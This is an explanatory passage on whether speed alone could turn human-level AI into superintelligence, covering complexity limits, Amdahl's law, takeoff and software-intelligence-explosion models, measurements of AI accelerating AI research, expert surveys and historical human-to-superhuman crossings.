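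The speed argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, but people can check whether a mind meets it one field at a time. An athlete can win all five events of a pentathlon even if there is no such thing as general athletic ability. But Pinker's examples count against relying on speed alone, because a faster version of a mind that is brilliant at physics and naive about politics will have the same strengths and weaknesses.

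Kelly also argues that a mind designed to do everything will always perform worse than specialised systems, because engineers can't optimise for everything at once. But general language models overtook programs built only to translate, which suggests otherwise.

### Limits from complexity theory

Some critics argue that many important problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a very powerful machine would make little progress on them. The writer Ramez Naam applied this idea to AI that designs better AI. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

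That figure doesn't fit his example. It assumes that the team could only build something as intelligent as itself, but the team has just built something twice as intelligent. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI can do twice as much design work in the same time, so its successor's intelligence is 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next ones reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4 without reaching it. So Naam was right that there would be no explosion under his assumptions, but the AI would still improve on itself.

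In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes Naam's argument and objects that it holds computing resources fixed. An AI could earn money to buy more hardware, or design better chips.

Gwern replies more generally that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The shortest round trip through many cities is hard to find exactly, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need good vision.

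The limits described by complexity theory apply to brains as much as to computers, so they don't protect people from being overtaken. A machine only has to find better approximate answers than people do. Gwern thinks even small advantages on individual tasks can have large consequences, because they add up. But Pinker's point about searching possible theories still applies. A thousandfold increase in speed helps very little on an exponential problem with no shortcut.

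### Why thinking is not enough

Kelly's best-known objection is that most problems require more than thought. In *Thinkism* (The Technium), he gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve them. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Biologists have to do experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly (2017) later extended the argument to AI, saying that inventing new kinds of minds also takes trial and error.

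Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and someone makes the thinking k times faster, the whole project goes S times faster:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a five-year project consists of four years of thinking and one year of experiments, so that p is 0.8. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about a day and a half. The experiments still take a year, so the project goes only about five times faster. The table shows other cases.

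| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A mathematician is close to the bottom row because proofs don't need a laboratory. A psychotherapist is closer to the top because most of a session is spent talking and listening at the patient's pace. A faster AI therapist couldn't make one patient recover much sooner, but it could treat many patients at once by thinking about the others while each one speaks.

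The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, argues that a superintelligence would change them. It could run many experiments in parallel, make them smaller, or choose them so well that ten taught it as much as a thousand. One robotic system already tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If better planning halved the year of experiments in the example above, the project would go about ten times faster instead of five. But some waiting can't be avoided, because finding out what a drug does to a patient after two months takes two months, however many drugs a laboratory tests at once.

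*Think Twice* also gives examples of inventions that seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but people didn't fly in one until 1783. This suggests that progress is sometimes limited by thought rather than data. The example gives less support to the speed argument, though. Millions of people had centuries to think of the balloon, so more time for the same kind of mind might not have been enough.

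Gwern considered the value of extra time using an imaginary device from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. The room would be surprisingly useless, because researchers inside couldn't order equipment or ask a colleague for advice, and they would come out a year older. An emulated researcher would have few of these problems, because it wouldn't age and could stay in touch with the outside world. At 365 times normal speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, but the researcher could do something else in the meantime. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing the sealed room.

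A fast mind can work on other tasks while it waits, but that doesn't finish the delayed project any sooner. This applies to building a better AI. If training a new model takes three months of computing, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait three months to see how well it works. If such waits take up half the project's original time, the project goes only about twice as fast. Faster chips would shorten the wait, but someone would have to design and manufacture them first.

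## Models, surveys and records of the step from human level to beyond

Economists and AI researchers have built models to estimate how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a period they call takeoff. The models account for the extra research that better AI could do, but also for limits on progress, since even a fast researcher has to wait for experiments and easy ideas run out. Expert surveys and the history of AI in particular fields offer other ways to estimate the length of takeoff.

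### How a takeoff model works

Shulman described a loop for emulated researchers in which better software lets the same chips do more research. Most takeoff models extend this loop to AI in general. But each discovery takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

The outcome depends on a number that economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, a simple version of the model is:

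growth rate = g × A^(1 − 1/r)

Here A is software efficiency, which starts at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If r is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research, but twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so it takes eight and a half months. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes two years even with twice as many researchers. The table continues both cases.

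| Value of r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

If r stayed at 2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. Real software would approach some limit before then, and r would fall.

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could stop it. Their model treats extra research the same whether it comes from more, faster or smarter copies. A value of r above 1 would therefore support Good's idea of self-improvement more than the claim that speed alone is enough.

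### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson built the best-known early takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He didn't try to pick the moment at which AI reaches human level.

His best guess was that the better system would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of computing used in training with the quality of the algorithms. He then modelled how quickly the largest training runs would grow by that factor as companies spent more and AI took over more of the research on chips and software. The research group Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and describes the work in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

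*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the answer at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. That result depends heavily on the guess that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold. If it had to grow only 100-fold, it would need half as many doublings.

### An explosion in software alone

Davidson's 2023 model included chips. Because chip factories take years to build, while a company can deploy better software almost at once, later research has concentrated on whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that it could, because past research on algorithms seemed productive enough to overcome diminishing returns.

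Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

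They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The figure for the limits came from interviews, and one author later described it as "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

The paper also translates software gains into numbers of AI researchers. It quotes one estimate that a millionfold gain might allow a thousand times as many copies, each considerably more capable but thinking only four times as fast. A company could then go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

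In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite further estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, its pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, stress that the data are limited.

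### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments that run on computer chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, ten times as many researchers with the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour replaces computing easily, so an intelligence explosion on existing chips is plausible. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that version, labour can hardly replace computing, so cleverer or faster researchers would achieve little without more chips.

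Chan and colleagues think nobody yet has the data to choose between the two. Small experiments may be a poor guide to how a much larger model will behave, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might make this more reliable. Training runs can take three months or longer, which may also slow progress. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

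A third brake on progress is work that AI can't do at all. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology has two separate effects. It lets each chip do more AI research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so a slow one holds up the rest. If technology had only the first effect, like a mind that gains speed but no new abilities, AI would do its own tasks faster and faster, but the human tasks would still limit progress. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so it may be too optimistic.

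Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these effects in one condition. AI progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if:

a + b × c > 1

A 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms directly changes the amount of new improvement per year by a% and raises AI ability by b%. A 1% gain in AI ability raises the amount of new improvement per year by c%. The total effect is a + b × c. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. If c is also 0.5, the total is 0.85 and growth fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. The values can fall later, so the acceleration may be temporary.

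They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain had been about 9% per point, a rough figure based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. Over ten points, gains of 15% multiply productivity by about four, while gains of 9% multiply it by about 2.4. So in September 2026 the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

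Even a strong feedback loop in which AI improves AI might not produce a better scientist or psychiatrist. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability at improving AI from broad ability at other valuable work, and the first could improve much faster than the second. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. An AI that changes a training program can quickly find out whether the change worked, whereas biological research depends on slower and noisier feedback from the world.

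### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Staff collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models then rated the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work counted as at least a collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

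The company says it publishes such figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, so that outsiders can follow progress. The company made these estimates itself, using its own product to investigate and judge. A share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

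METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

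The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic could also remove confidential material before publication, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument properly. However, the finding seems to have surprised METR's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

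Doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

1. AI ability depends on training compute as well as software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
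2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of research labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure might need to be about ten.

Anthropic staff had informally reported that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is close to a real-life test of the speed argument. On Cotra's figures, people who work ten times faster double the rate of progress. By the same square-root rule, researchers who work a thousand times faster would at first speed up software progress only about 32 times.

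Controlled studies can check self-reports like the staff's. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short professional writing tasks to 453 people and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half finished in about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. In field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

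Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR got a very different result in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. Many programmers had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

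These experiments are the best evidence of how a tool affects one kind of work at one time. They are too short to reveal a feedback loop, and all of them used much weaker AI than Anthropic's staff have now. But people misjudged the direction of the effect in 2025 and could also be misjudging its size in 2026, so the twelvefold figure deserves less weight than METR's measurements.

### What experts expect

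Surveys have asked AI researchers how soon AI would advance beyond human level once it got there. In a 2012 and 2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016 and 2022, using a far stricter definition under which machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". All of these surveys asked respondents to assume that such machines exist and to estimate the chance that AI would move beyond that level within two years and within thirty.

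| Survey | The next step | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 10% | 60% |

The table gives the median answers. Typical respondents thought superintelligence would probably follow within a generation, but gave only a one-in-ten chance of it arriving as fast as the speed argument suggests. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI no smarter than a person but extremely cheap to run would have qualified. The two-year figure didn't change even with this broader meaning.

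In 2023 AI Impacts asked a larger group how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance.

Surveys record experts' beliefs, which are unstable. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047, but the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

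More recent forecasts come from interviews, mostly with people who work on AI. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that they expected AI that can do all-round office work in one to two years and AI beyond the top experts in three to five, a gap of one to four years. They also named things that could prevent this. Beren Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still cope badly with the real world. Charlie O'Neill suggested that further progress might need a fundamentally new method, which today's AI may be unable to invent.

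### The November 2026 debate

Earlier in the year, Patel (2026) would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By that autumn, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His main reason is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing school contests to solving famous problems in about two years. He argues that it did so by persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas, without inventing deep new theories. Mathematicians value new theories for their own sake, but AI companies mostly want methods that make training work better, and they can test each one. So Patel thinks the kind of research that AI is already good at matters more in AI development than in mathematics.

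The analogy has a weak point, because a training experiment can cost far more to run than a proof checker. Patel also accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. His forecast requires AI to overcome that weakness after it has taken over AI research.

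On 27 November Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20%.

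Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips and roughly the same data. Kokotajlo thinks the models' r will probably stay above 1 for a long time and that experiments won't be a serious bottleneck. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI's other weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly afterwards.

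Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still a long way off, but he used to be more cautious. The first part of Patel's 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Others' views are closer to Kokotajlo's. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nothing slows AI development.

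All these forecasts concern AI that improves itself. None of the forecasters expects superintelligence merely because someone runs a human-level system on faster chips.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

In some fields, AI has already gone from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best, and the dates are on record.

| Field | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1956: a program beats a beginner at a simplified version of the game | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 41 years |
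| Chess, upper part of the range | 1983: the program Belle earns the title of master | 1997: as above | 14 years |
| Go, upper part of the range | 2012: the program Zen beats a top professional who gives it a four-stone head start | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | 5 years |
| Forecasting, upper part of the range | 2025: the best bots trail professional forecasters by 20 points per question | 2026: a statistical tie | About 1 year |

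Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), written for the prediction site Metaculus, compares human and bot forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring, but had been 20 points a year earlier.

The crossings have become faster, but the table isn't enough to prove a trend. Researchers began serious work on forecasting bots only when they already had strong language models, an advantage that early chess programs lacked. People also chose to measure these fields because their results are scored, and nobody has comparable dates for running a laboratory or treating psychosis. Bots that tie with professional forecasters are also still a long way from being far better than them.

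Chess also provides a clean test of how speed affects playing strength. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, had versions of the program play each other, varying only how many half-moves ahead they looked. Each extra half-move took roughly six times as much computing. Looking nine half-moves ahead instead of four raised the program's rating from about 1,200, a weak club player, to about 2,300, a master. The first extra half-move added more than 300 points, and the last added only about 120.

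So running an unchanged program faster was enough to raise it through much of the human range, with shrinking returns. Language models follow a similar pattern in mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, introduced in 2024, scored steadily higher on a school contest each time it had several times longer to think. Because both results are measurements, they support the speed argument more strongly than the philosophers' examples do. But chess and contest mathematics are close to ideal cases for that argument, because a program needs no outside information to find the answer.

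### How fast current models are

Leading language models typically produce between 50 and 200 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens a second is 4,500 words a minute. Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute and type at about 50. At that rate, a model writes about 19 times as fast as an adult reads and 90 times as fast as an adult types.

By that measure, AI passed human speed years ago. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, wrote faster than people read but still got simple arithmetic wrong. Fast output is therefore not evidence of superintelligence, though this doesn't refute the speed argument, which starts with a mind at human level.

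A model's writing speed also overstates its thinking speed. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens of notes before it answers. At 100 tokens a second, 60,000 tokens take ten minutes, and a person might solve the same problem in fewer steps. The time to finish a whole task is a fairer comparison. By Patel's account, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which had resisted mathematicians for decades. But that figure doesn't separate the speed of each copy from the number of copies, because a company can run many at once.

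METR compares AI with people by the length of the tasks AI can handle, where length is the time a human expert needs. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems could handle AI research tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and have since progressed to tasks of hours or days. People have to do the tasks first to establish their length, which becomes slow and expensive when each one takes weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If so, AI could pass human level in this work without anyone knowing precisely when.

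### Whether "human level" is a single point

Timing the step from human level to superintelligence requires deciding when it starts. Present systems make this hard. They prove theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't, and they forecast about as well as professionals. Yet according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

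The measured time from human-level to superhuman AI can depend on how human level is defined. For example, AI might pass the average chemist in 2027 and the best chemist in 2029, then the average psychiatrist in 2035 and the best psychiatrist in 2037. It would then become superhuman in both fields ten years after first reaching human level in either, but only two years after reaching human level in both.

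The surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts defines human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, so its two-year period starts later, when less progress remains to be made. Respondents to both surveys still gave the same 10% chance of going beyond human level within two years, which suggests that few of them considered the definition in detail.

Davidson's range from 20% to 100% of tasks doesn't require a single starting point, and it allows AI to be superhuman at some tasks while it can't do others. The speed argument instead assumes one mind that matches people at every task and then changes only in speed. Existing systems have been faster than people from the start and have gained their other abilities one at a time.
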